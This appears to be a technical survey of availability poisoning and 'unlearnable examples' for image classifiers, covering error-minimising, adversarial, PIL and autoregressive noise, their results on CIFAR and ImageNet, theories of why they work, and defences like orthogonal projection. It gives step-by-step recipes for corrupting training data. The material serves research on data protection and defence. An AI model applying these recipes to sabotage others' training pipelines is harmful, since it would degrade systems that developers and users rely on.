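In DeepConfuse the two levels of the problem work against each other. Here, both the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ and the noise $\delta_i$ lower the same loss. The attacker alternates between them:

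1. Train the surrogate, a ResNet-18, for ten steps on images with the current noise.
2. Change each image in 20 small steps that lower the surrogate's loss on its correct label. Each step moves every colour value by $\varepsilon/10$, and the attacker cuts back any total change larger than $\varepsilon$.
3. Repeat both steps until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy training images.

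Step 2 uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which attackers normally use to raise a network's loss. Huang and colleagues used it to lower the loss instead. They trained the surrogate only briefly between rounds, presumably because a well-trained surrogate would fit the photographs themselves, leaving little loss for the noise to remove.

This procedure produces sample-wise noise, which differs for every image. Huang and colleagues also made class-wise noise, a single pattern for all images of a class. To make it, the attacker goes through the images of the class and takes one PGD step for each, updating the same pattern each time. She needs only a fifth of the training images for this, and can add the finished pattern to any others. But someone who inspects the data may find a class-wise pattern more easily, for instance by averaging all the images of a class.

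With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, sample-wise noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%, and class-wise noise lowered it from 94.95% to 16.42%. The clean figures differ because they come from separate training runs. The two kinds of noise differed more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 14.81% with sample-wise noise and 3.95% with class-wise noise. On CIFAR-10, generating sample-wise noise took about 60% as long as an ordinary training run, and generating class-wise noise took about 10% as long.

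Class-wise noise can do harm without being optimised. Random noise shared by all the images of a class also stopped a network from learning the photographs, but only after about 15 passes through the data, whereas error-minimising noise worked throughout training. With random noise, a developer who saved the network earlier in training would still have a useful classifier.

An owner can also make the noise without the rest of the dataset. Huang and colleagues designed class-wise noise on ImageNet photographs, matched each CIFAR-10 class to a similar ImageNet class (Siamese cats for cats, oxen for deer) and added the noise to the CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on these images had an accuracy of only about 10%. When they protected only the bird images, the network misclassified most real birds but still recognised the other nine classes.

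Their test on faces was closer to the intended use. They protected the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection, using noise designed on pictures of 100 other people. The trained network recognised new photographs of the protected people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it was still fairly accurate at determining whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the 10,525 unprotected people, and this ability extends to faces it was not trained to identify. The noise would therefore give these 50 people little protection from a system that matches a new picture against a stored one.

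### Adversarial examples with their original labels

Huang and colleagues had also tried noise that raises the surrogate's loss. They ran PGD for 20 steps on each image against a trained ResNet-18, but networks trained on the perturbed images still learned normally. Later in 2021, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that essentially the same attack was the strongest yet.

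Their attacker trains a surrogate on clean images and then fixes its parameters $\theta^*$. In the untargeted version of the attack, she solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \sum_i L\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr).$$

Turner and colleagues had used the same kind of perturbation to make pictures hard to recognise before adding a trigger. Here the attacker adds no trigger and releases the altered images, known as adversarial examples, under their correct labels.

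The class-targeted version chooses the wrong answer in advance. If $g(y)$ is a different class for each class $y$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \sum_i L\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_i)\bigr).$$

For example, Fowl and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 cat image towards "frog" and every frog image towards "truck". The released cat images still show cats and are still labelled "cat".

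The whole attack takes three steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the clean images for 40 passes, then stop changing it.
2. Run 250 steps of PGD on each image to raise the loss on its correct label, or to lower the loss on the chosen wrong one.
3. Release the altered images with their original labels.

The surrogate does not have to adapt to the noise, so the attacker can process each image separately. A social media company could perturb photographs as users upload them. Fowl and colleagues report these accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights:

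| Attack | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | ImageNet, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | ImageNet, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56% | 94.56% | 66.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted | 40.14% | 6.25% | 45.07% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted | 23.79% | 7.25% | 3.57% | 1.45% |

The class-targeted attack is more dependable, although the untargeted attack scored slightly better in one column. An untargeted attack pushes each image towards a wrong class without specifying which one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Fowl and colleagues found that these pushes can concentrate on relatively few classes. Many labels then share the same kind of noise, so learning the noise does little to help the victim model tell those labels apart. The untargeted results also varied with the starting noise, and the table shows one of the better attempts.

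This attack's success is surprising because Yuan and Wu had found that noise designed for one image at a time hardly lowered accuracy. The fixed surrogate probably explains the difference. In the class-targeted attack, it gives every cat image the features of the same wrong class, so the noise is consistent across a class even though the attacker designs it for each image separately.

The surrogate has to be an ordinary network. When Fowl and colleagues used a surrogate trained to resist adversarial examples, the poison left the victim's accuracy at 82%. The surrogate's architecture mattered less. Poison from a VGG-19 lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 19%, and poison from a simple convolutional network lowered it to 10%.

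Earlier in 2021, the same group's *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* had adapted gradient matching to lower overall accuracy, but a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data still reached 53.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the same comparison, the network reached 31.10% with DeepConfuse's noise, 19.85% with error-minimising noise and 90.52% with random noise.

### Why short attacks had seemed to fail

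Liu and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the number of PGD steps, since Huang and colleagues used 20 and Fowl and colleagues used 250. Tests by Fowl and colleagues support this explanation. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 76% accuracy when the poison was made with a single large step, 16.5% with 50 steps, 9.9% with 100 and 6.3% with 250.

An attack on a trained network succeeds as soon as the answer changes, which may take only a few steps. Poisoning is harder because the added pattern must be easier for a new network to learn than the original image. Further steps can keep strengthening the pattern long after the surrogate begins to give the wrong answer. This may also explain why accuracy fell only to 48% when Fowl and colleagues tried the Carlini–Wagner loss, which usually does little or nothing to increase confidence in an answer that is already wrong.

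The number of steps may not be the whole explanation. Fowl and colleagues did not test 20 steps, and 50 were already enough for a strong attack. The two groups also trained their surrogates separately, and an untargeted attack can turn out badly by chance.

The extra steps take time. Fowl and colleagues report that a typical CIFAR-10 experiment takes six hours on four GPUs, including training the surrogate. An attacker who already has a trained network and makes only one attempt per image could cut this to about an eighth.

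### Opposite losses, similar damage

Error-minimising noise lowers the surrogate's loss on an image and adversarial noise raises it, yet both ruin the victim's test accuracy. Both can work because the attacker trains the surrogate for error-minimising noise on the noisy images while designing them, but trains the surrogate for adversarial noise only on clean images. A high loss for a network trained on clean images does not imply a high loss for one trained on the poison.

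| | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Trains on the noisy images | Trains on clean images, then stays fixed |
| Surrogate's loss on the correct label | Falls | Rises |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the noise | 20% (sample-wise) | 6–7% |

A new victim model starts with random weights, so it has not yet learned to associate frog features with the label "frog". If every training image labelled "cat" contains faint frog features, the model can learn to use those features to recognise "cat". In tests by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images but only 6.16% of the same images without the poison. A developer with only the poisoned data could measure only the first figure, so training would appear to have succeeded.

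Reducing accuracy to 6% rather than 20% does not necessarily make adversarial noise better for a data owner. As with DeepConfuse, accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing means that the network has learned something about the real classes. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer to judge such noise by how close the victim's accuracy is to that of guessing, while Fowl and colleagues wanted accuracy as low as possible.

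The two kinds of noise also behave differently when the owner protects only some of the images. Huang and colleagues added class-wise noise to part of the training set, then tested whether the same patterns worked as backdoor triggers on test images. Adversarial patterns redirected more than 75% of the test images to the attacker's chosen class when only a fifth of the training images carried them. Error-minimising patterns had to be on about four fifths of the training images to do as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that training gives more weight to difficult images, so the network retains more of the noise in them.

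### A linear classifier as the surrogate

Both attacks still need a deep network. Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, replaces it with a linear classifier that has no bias term. A linear classifier gets only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images right, so it is a very poor imitation of any network a victim would use.

The linear surrogate does not have to be a good classifier, because the attacker only needs a pattern that the victim model can learn easily. A deep network can learn anything that a linear classifier can. Small changes to many pixels can also have a large combined effect on a linear score. If the weights for one class have an average size of 0.01, changing one colour value by 8/255 moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount, each in the right direction, moves the score by about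 0.96.

Let $f_w$ be the linear classifier's predicted probabilities, $u$ an equal probability for every class, and KL a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each image, the attacker minimises

$$\lambda\,L\bigl(f_w(\delta),\,y\bigr) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f_w(x-\delta)\,\big\|\,u\bigr),$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$. The first term is small when the classifier can identify the label from $\delta$ alone. The second is small when the classifier cannot tell what the altered image shows. The released image is $x-\delta$, so the attacker subtracts the pattern, and the victim learns to recognise a class by the pattern's negative.

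The algorithm needs no bilevel optimisation:

1. Train the linear classifier on the clean images for 30 rounds, then fix it.
2. Start with random noise between $-8/255$ and $8/255$ for each image.
3. Take 30 PGD steps to lower the two-part loss, and cut back any change larger than 8/255.
4. Subtract the result from each image.

PIL is closer to adversarial poisoning than to error-minimising noise. The attacker uses a fixed surrogate trained on clean data and raises its loss on the correct class by subtracting a pattern that the surrogate associates with that class.

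A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 92.11% accuracy, and one trained on PIL's version reached 12.77%. The other four networks tested scored between 14% and 20%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 72.70% to 2.11%. Liu and colleagues generated the PIL noise for CIFAR-10 in 40.53 seconds. On the same equipment, error-minimising noise took 27.5 minutes, about 40 times as long, and class-targeted adversarial poisoning took 11 hours, about 1,000 times as long.

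Nearly all the damage comes from the first term of the loss. In separate runs with ordinary data augmentation, accuracy was 16% with both terms, 13% with the first term alone and 91% with the second alone. The three-point gap between the first two results probably means little, because repeated tests of the standard version also differed by about three points. The second term helped the attack when the victim used Cutout augmentation, which hides random squares of each training image. Adding it then lowered accuracy from 22% to 12%.

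To check what the victim network had learned, Liu and colleagues added the noise from a randomly chosen training image to each clean test photograph. The network predicted the training image's label 96.36% of the time, which shows that it relied mainly on the noise rather than the photograph.

They also argue that this noise makes the whole network behave more like a linear classifier, which is where PIL gets its name. They tested this indirectly with a single-step adversarial attack, which tends to work better against networks whose output changes roughly in proportion to the input. An attack of size 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44 points in a network trained on equal numbers of clean and PIL images, and by 28 points in one trained on the clean images alone. The seven other kinds of noise they tested also made networks more vulnerable. However, a network that relies on faint patterns could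 be easy to fool without being linear, so these results are weaker evidence for the theory than the success of PIL itself.

### Why clean images keep their value

None of the three methods does much damage if a substantial part of the training set stays clean. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with some of the images perturbed, compared with training on the clean part alone:

| Noise | Share perturbed | Clean part only | Clean and perturbed |
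|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 80% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Adversarial | 80% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| PIL | 60% | 88.6% | 89.7% |

The perturbed images add very little, which is what a data owner wants, but they do not spoil the others. Liu and colleagues explain this with the gradients of the two groups. Let $\alpha$ be the perturbed share, $L_c$ the average loss on the clean images and $L_u$ the average loss on the perturbed ones. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the clean loss by approximately

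$$-\eta\Bigl[(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u\Bigr].$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the last term disappears. The network then learns from the clean images as if the poisoned images were absent, but with smaller steps. To do real harm, the attacker would need the gradients to point in opposite directions, as DeepConfuse tries to arrange.

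Liu and colleagues assume that the gradients stay at right angles throughout training, but their measurements support this only for the later stages. For adversarial poisoning, the gradients pointed in almost the same direction in each of the first three passes through the data, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which fell close to zero by the ninth pass. They also took these measurements while training only on perturbed data, although the argument concerns a mixture of clean and perturbed data.

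### PIL and its contemporaries

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, presented another method two months after PIL. Their MI-UE alternates between training a surrogate and changing the noise, like error-minimising noise. Instead of lowering the classification loss, the noise makes the surrogate's features more alike for images of the same class and less alike for images of different classes. Neither group tested the other's method, but both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and included three of the same older attacks:

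| Noise | Accuracy in the tests by Liu and colleagues | Accuracy in the tests by Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Neural tangent (NTGA) | 30.2% | 23.1% |
| Error-minimising | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| PIL | 12.9% | not tested |
| MI-UE | not tested | 10.0% |

The two studies report nearly the same results for error-minimising noise, but their results for the adversarial attack are 19.1% and 11.2%. The original paper reported 7.25% for the class-targeted version. Given this much variation, the three-point difference between PIL and MI-UE is too small to establish which is stronger. Both are close to the 10% expected from guessing.

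MI-UE takes much longer, at about 3.6 hours for CIFAR-10, which Zhu and colleagues report is 1.5 times as long as error-minimising noise. That implies about 2.4 hours for error-minimising noise, but Liu and colleagues generated it in less than half an hour, so times from different papers are only roughly comparable. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports a total of about 21 minutes for CIFAR-10. Hand-made noise, which needs no surrogate, took Liu and colleagues 2.5 seconds.

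MI-UE works with smaller changes than the class-targeted adversarial attack and on a wider range of networks. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, it lowered accuracy to 10.49%, while the adversarial attack reached only 23.79%. Zhu and colleagues also tested a two-layer fully connected network, which scored 56.2% on clean data, 55.8% with adversarial noise, 32.5% with error-minimising noise and 17.8% with MI-UE. The adversarial attack exploits features that deep convolutional networks pick up, so it hardly affects a network that cannot pick them up.

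Since accuracy on CIFAR-10 can hardly fall further, researchers have turned to noise that is harder to remove. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a noise generator like DeepConfuse's but trains it to lower the surrogate's loss, as in error-minimising noise. Each training step deletes a random band of spatial frequencies from the noisy image. The band can carry anything from broad shapes to fine texture. The generator therefore has to spread its noise across all the bands, so if a developer filters out one, enough noise remains in the others to degrade the model.

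## Why the perturbations stop a network from learning

A small example shows how correctly labelled data can mislead a learner. The training set has two points with two features each: (1, 0) with the label +1, and (−1, 0) with the label −1. The first feature predicts the label perfectly, and the second is useless. An attacker then sets the second feature of each point to three times that point's label. The points become (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the labels do not change.

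Suppose the learner uses least squares, which looks for weights $w$ that make the score $w \cdot x$ match the label. Many weights fit both points exactly, including (1, 0), which ignores the attacker's feature. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights:

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; w_1 + 3w_2 = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = (0.1,\; 0.3).$$

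Each training step adds a multiple of the training inputs to the weights. In both inputs, the attacker's feature (the second) is three times the first, so its weight grows three times as fast, and it ends up contributing nine tenths of every training score.

Suppose the second feature in ordinary inputs is Gaussian noise $z$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new point with the label +1 then scores $0.1 + 0.3z$, which is negative whenever $z$ is below −1/3. That happens about 37% of the time, so the error rate rises from 0 to 37% even though every label is correct. If the second feature were always 0 in ordinary inputs, the same classifier would make no errors, so the attack needs a feature that varies in ordinary data for reasons unrelated to the label.

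*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a maximum-margin linear classifier weights perfectly predictive features in proportion to their strength, as least squares does. Logistic regression approaches such a classifier after long training on separable data.

In images, as PIL showed, tiny shifts in many colour values can add up to a strong feature. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values shifts by 8/255, the whole change has a Euclidean length of

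$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

If the colour values of clean images varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the output of a linear detector with a weight vector of length 1 would also have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding the pattern it detects would shift that output by 1.74, or about seven standard deviations. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a detector's output varies more for broad patterns, such as overall brightness, and less for fine textures. A faint pattern therefore stands out more when it is a fine texture.

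### Linear shortcuts

The second feature in the example is a shortcut because it predicts the label only in the training data, like the red herrings in Polygraph's signatures. Yu and colleagues proposed that image perturbations work the same way. They trained a linear classifier on only the noise from several attacks, giving each piece of noise the label of its image. The classifier fitted all the noise from DeepConfuse, NTGA, error-minimising noise and class-targeted adversarial poisoning, and 91.5% of the noise from untargeted adversarial poisoning. It fitted only 49.9% of clean images.

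To test whether separability causes the damage or is only a property the attacks share, Yu and colleagues also built an attack from separable noise alone. For each class, they picked a corner of a 25-dimensional cube and scattered random points around it, one per image. They arranged each point's 25 numbers in a 5-by-5 grid, enlarged each number to a square of 8 by 8 pixels, cropped the grid to the size of the image and scaled down its values. This took less than three seconds and required neither a network nor the images. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached 13.5% accuracy, compared with 94.7% after training on clean data. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%.

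Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is sufficient for an attack, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they generated the noise at full resolution, without the enlarged squares, it no longer worked against a network trained with routine random crops and flips. Shifting the image by one pixel scrambles a pattern that changes at every pixel but leaves most of an 8-by-8 square in place. A shortcut therefore has to keep predicting the label after the victim's training procedure alters the images.

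*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) describes linear shortcuts as the predominant explanation for why these attacks work. But the survey *SoK* (2026) reserves "shortcut" for noise made without gradients, which would exclude error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning.

### Noise that a linear classifier cannot read

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) provides a counterexample. It gives each class a rule for computing every noise value from neighbouring values.

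Suppose the noise in each image is a single row of numbers. In the first class, each number is the average of the two before it, so 4 and 8 lead to 6, 7 and 6.5. In the second class, each number is 1.5 times the last one minus half the one before that, so 4 and 8 lead to 10, 11 and 11.5. A simple test for the first class is to add half of one number to half of the next and subtract the third. The result is always 0 in the first row, but −4, −2 and −1 in the second. The test works for any starting numbers, so every image can have different noise that still follows the rule of its class.

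For images, the rule applies to a window of 3 by 3 pixels, in which eight values determine the ninth. The attacker fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides the window across the image to compute the remaining values. The attacker then discards the random border and scales the noise to a Euclidean length of 1. Each class has a separate rule for each colour.

This noise gives a linear classifier little it can use to tell the classes apart. If the starting numbers are −4 and −8 instead of 4 and 8, all the later numbers change sign too, but the row still belongs to the same class. Any weighted sum that is positive for one row is therefore negative for the other. A convolutional network can do much better, because its first layer slides small weighted sums across the image and its later layers can detect where the results are zero. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set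 the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly.

Autoregressive noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.62% to 11.75%. The same ten sets of rules also worked on two other ten-class image datasets, because the method doesn't depend on the images. Zhu and colleagues later found that a three-layer network without convolutions scored 62.0% when trained with the noise and 62.1% when trained on clean data. This fits the explanation well, but the noise also lowered a vision transformer's accuracy to 19.66%. That result surprised the noise's designers because they had aimed it at convolutions.

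Linearly separable noise isn't always easier for a network to learn. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues halved the length of the noise to 0.5, a ResNet-18 trained with autoregressive noise reached only 14.28% test accuracy. With a single random pattern for each class, it reached 93.76%, even though a linear classifier can trivially separate ten different fixed patterns. The network thus ignored the random patterns but learned the autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can't separate by class.

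Autoregressive noise can also interfere with what the network learns from clean images. Training on a clean 5% of CIFAR-10 gave 75% accuracy, and adding the other 95% with autoregressive noise lowered this to 63%. Liu and colleagues' argument that perturbed images leave the network free to learn from clean ones therefore seems to fail when very few clean images remain.

### What the network learns besides the shortcut

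A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned to recognise the pictures. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues tested this in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) by training a ResNet-18 on perturbed data and saving it after every pass. They then froze each saved feature extractor and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. If the features were useless, accuracy should have been no higher than the 36% reached with an untrained feature extractor.

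They also tried to remove the shortcut before training, with a method called orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the perturbed images. Its weights $W$ have one column for each class.
2. Find perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $Q$, that span the same space as the columns of $W$.
3. Replace each image $x$ by $x - QQ^{\top}x$, which removes its component in each of these directions.
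4. Train the network on the results.

These are their figures for CIFAR-10. The first two columns of results are the training accuracy of a linear classifier, and the rest are the test accuracy of a ResNet-18:

| Noise | Linear, noise only | Linear, whole images | Ordinary training | After projection | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54% | 94% | 90% | – |
| Random, one pattern per class | 100% | 100% | 10% | 90% | 67% |
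| Error-minimising, class-wise | 100% | 100% | 14% | 90% | 34% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100% | 100% | 25% | 65% | 40% |
| Neural tangent (NTGA) | 100% | 31% | 41% | 82% | 57% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 100% | 62% | 8% | 15% | 70% |
| Autoregressive | 40% | 54% | 14% | 13% | 59% |

For class-wise noise, the projection restored nearly all the accuracy by removing ten directions out of 3,072, which is strong evidence that a linear shortcut caused the damage. The projection also raised accuracy from 15% to 88% against an attack that changes the same single pixel in every image of a class.

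The projection failed on adversarial noise, even though that noise is perfectly separable by itself. A linear classifier trained on the whole images did not isolate the noise, as the 62% in the table shows. Separability of the noise alone can therefore be misleading, because the victim has to detect the noise within an image.

Some of these figures depend on the experimental setup. A linear classifier fitted only 31% of the NTGA images here, but 99.8% in the tests by Hapuarachchi and Xiong. Zhu and colleagues report 85% accuracy after projection for autoregressive noise, compared with 13% in the table.

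The projection can also remove real information. In the two-point example, the learned weights point along (1, 3), and removing that direction turns both training points into (0, 0). Removing ten directions matters little for CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the projection removes 100 directions, and this lowered accuracy on clean data from 74% to 27%.

A network trained on perturbed data can learn useful features as well as the shortcut, as the last column of the table shows. The features learned from adversarial poisoning were almost twice as useful as untrained ones, and they improved throughout training. With autoregressive noise, the network learned useful features during the first few passes and then lost them. Class-wise error-minimising noise left a ResNet-18 with features slightly worse than untrained ones, so in that case the network learned very little about the pictures.

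Training a new last layer tests the network's features, but it is a poor way to obtain a classifier. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report results for the best saved version of each network, and training the new layer requires 5,000 clean images. A developer with those images could do better by training on them alone, which gave 81% accuracy in the 2022 experiments.

### Real features with the wrong label

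The useful features left by adversarial poisoning make sense if its noise consists of features of real objects. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had already argued that it does. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

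$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y\,f(x)\,\bigr] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0.$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. The shape of a dog's ears is probably robust, since a faint change can't remove it. A subtle texture common in dog photographs might help a network just as much, yet a faint change could reverse it. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

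To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on this dataset still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. It could not have learned to do this from the visible contents of the training images, so it must have learned from the faint changes, which contained genuine features of the labelled classes.

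Adversarial poisoning uses the same altered photograph but keeps the label "dog", so the network learns to associate cat features with dogs. Fowl and colleagues point out that clean images then act as adversarial examples for a network trained on the poison.

Accuracy can fall below the level of guessing when the attacker reverses a feature that predicts the label in ordinary data. In the two-point example, suppose that the second feature is a weak but genuine clue, equal to half the label in ordinary data, and the attacker sets it to −3 times the label. The training points are now (1, −3) and (−1, 3), and least squares gives the weights (0.1, −0.3). An ordinary point (1, 0.5) has the label +1 but scores 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the classifier gets it wrong, along with every other ordinary point. If the shortcut were only absent or random in ordinary data, the classifier should end up guessing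 instead.

Two experiments with different kinds of surrogate support this account, because in both the poison worked best when it contained the kind of feature that the victim learns. Adversarial training forces a network to give up non-robust features, so noise made with an adversarially trained surrogate should contain mainly robust ones. Such noise left an ordinary victim with 82% accuracy (see the previous section). *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports that noise from an ordinary surrogate had little effect on an adversarially trained victim, while noise from an adversarially trained surrogate lowered that victim's accuracy on attacked test images from about 50% to about 30%.

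Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples arise in this way. They cite another researcher's examples that fool a network without using any feature that a new network could learn from.

### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues sought one explanation for all these attacks. They point out that linear shortcuts should also harm linear classifiers, yet error-minimising noise lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 39% to 32%, while it lowered a ResNet-18's from 94% to 24%. Their explanation, published in 2026, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are unrelated.

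Let $Z$ be the features that the victim's network computes from a clean image, and $Z'$ the features it computes from the perturbed version. Zhu and colleagues claim that effective perturbations always reduce the mutual information $I(Z,Z')$. In other words, the network represents the perturbed image in a way that reveals less about the original. Their main theorem is

$$R_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; R_{\text{pert}} - 4\,I(Z,Z') + 4\,H(Y) + \tfrac12\, d(Z,Z').$$

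Here $R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{pert}}$ are the network's expected errors on clean and perturbed images, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of features are. Training makes $R_{\text{pert}}$ small and the attacker can't change $H(Y)$, so lower mutual information raises the right-hand side.

However, the right-hand side is only an upper limit, so raising it allows more errors on clean images but doesn't cause them. The limit is also loose. With ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the theorem doesn't constrain the error rate unless $I(Z,Z')$ is above 2.

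The proof assumes that the clean features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that the perturbation adds an independent Gaussian shift. An attacker calculates the perturbation from the image, so it isn't obvious that the shift would be independent of the clean features. The shift must also be large enough, and Zhu and colleagues say that adding random noise to the features can meet this requirement with a negligible effect on performance. Finally, the proof requires the features of a blend of two images to be at least as uncertain as a blend of the two images' features.

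A second theorem connects mutual information to something an attacker can control. If the perturbed features of each class $y$ are close to Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_y$, then approximately

$$I(Z,Z') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_y\Bigl[\tfrac12\log\bigl((2\pi e)^{k}\det\Sigma_y\bigr)\Bigr] - H(Z' \mid Z),$$

where $k$ is the number of features. (The published statement adds the last term, but the proof subtracts it.) The determinant is small when the features of a class form a tight cluster, and features that are nearly identical reveal little about which image they came from. This is the reasoning behind MI-UE, the group's own attack. Zhu and colleagues treat $H(Z' \mid Z)$ as a constant once the attack method and training algorithm are fixed, although it could change as the attacker changes the noise.

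The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems. Mutual information is hard to estimate for hundreds of features at once, so the researchers projected the features onto random lines, estimated it along each line and took the average. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Test accuracy | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.712 |
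| Random, different for each image | 94.1% | 0.675 |
| Error-minimising | 24.2% | 0.640 |
| Neural tangent (NTGA) | 23.1% | 0.613 |
| Adversarial | 11.2% | 0.587 |
| Autoregressive | 17.4% | 0.562 |
| MI-UE | 10.0% | 0.497 |

Across all the attacks Zhu and colleagues tested, the loss of accuracy and the loss of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that the attacks fell in the same order on both measures. The linear separability of the noise had a correlation of only 0.03 with the loss of accuracy. Three other estimates of mutual information showed a similar trend. When Zhu and colleagues changed the error-minimising attack to reduce mutual information directly, the victim's accuracy fell further, from 24.2% to 15.6%.

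But the amount of mutual information lost does not determine how much accuracy falls. Random noise reduced mutual information by 0.037 and accuracy by 0.3 points, while error-minimising noise reduced mutual information by 0.072 and accuracy by 70 points. When the victim used adversarial training, error-minimising noise still reduced mutual information by 0.073, but accuracy was only half a point lower than with adversarial training on clean data.

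### Which explanation fits which attack

Linear shortcuts best explain the damage from class-wise noise, the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues, and the single-pixel attack, because removing the linear pattern restores the network's accuracy. They probably also explain much of the damage from sample-wise error-minimising noise, where projection recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. The explanation fits PIL too, since a linear classifier was enough to design it.

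Explaining autoregressive noise requires a broader version of the idea, in which the pattern only has to be easy for the victim's kind of network to learn. This version is harder to test because what counts as easy depends on the network, the size of the noise and the training procedure. The hand-built convolutional network is useful evidence because it shows in advance that a simple solution exists.

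Non-robust features explain why adversarial poisoning pushes accuracy below random guessing and why the network still learns useful features, which shortcuts alone do not explain. The two explanations are compatible, since a real feature attached to the wrong label is also a shortcut. Both may also apply to DeepConfuse, since networks trained on its poisoned data could recognise a class from the noise alone but did far worse than guessing on clean MNIST digits.

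Mutual information covers the widest range of attacks, including autoregressive noise, but it describes a result of training and doesn't identify what the network learned instead of the picture. An attacker can use it to design stronger noise, but a developer who has only the perturbed images can't measure it because the calculation requires the clean originals.

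## What undoes the attack

The perturbations work only while they are easier for a network to learn than the pictures themselves. Including clean images in the training data disrupts the attack without any special technique, because clean images lack the added pattern and the network has to use the picture itself to classify them.

### When some images stay clean

In the earlier tests of error-minimising and adversarial noise, a ResNet-18 still reached 87–88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when four fifths of the training images carried the noise. An attacker who wants to make the model useless must therefore poison nearly all the training data, which Cinà and colleagues call a very demanding requirement. They think it is still unclear whether such attacks could significantly subvert a deep network in practice.

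Huang and colleagues assume that an owner has full control of her own pictures before release but cannot change them afterward or access the rest of the training set. This answers the objection only because an owner, unlike a saboteur, can succeed even if the finished model is accurate. She needs her pictures to add nothing to what the developer could learn from the rest. By that measure the noise worked well, since adding the protected images raised accuracy by less than three points over training on the clean images alone.

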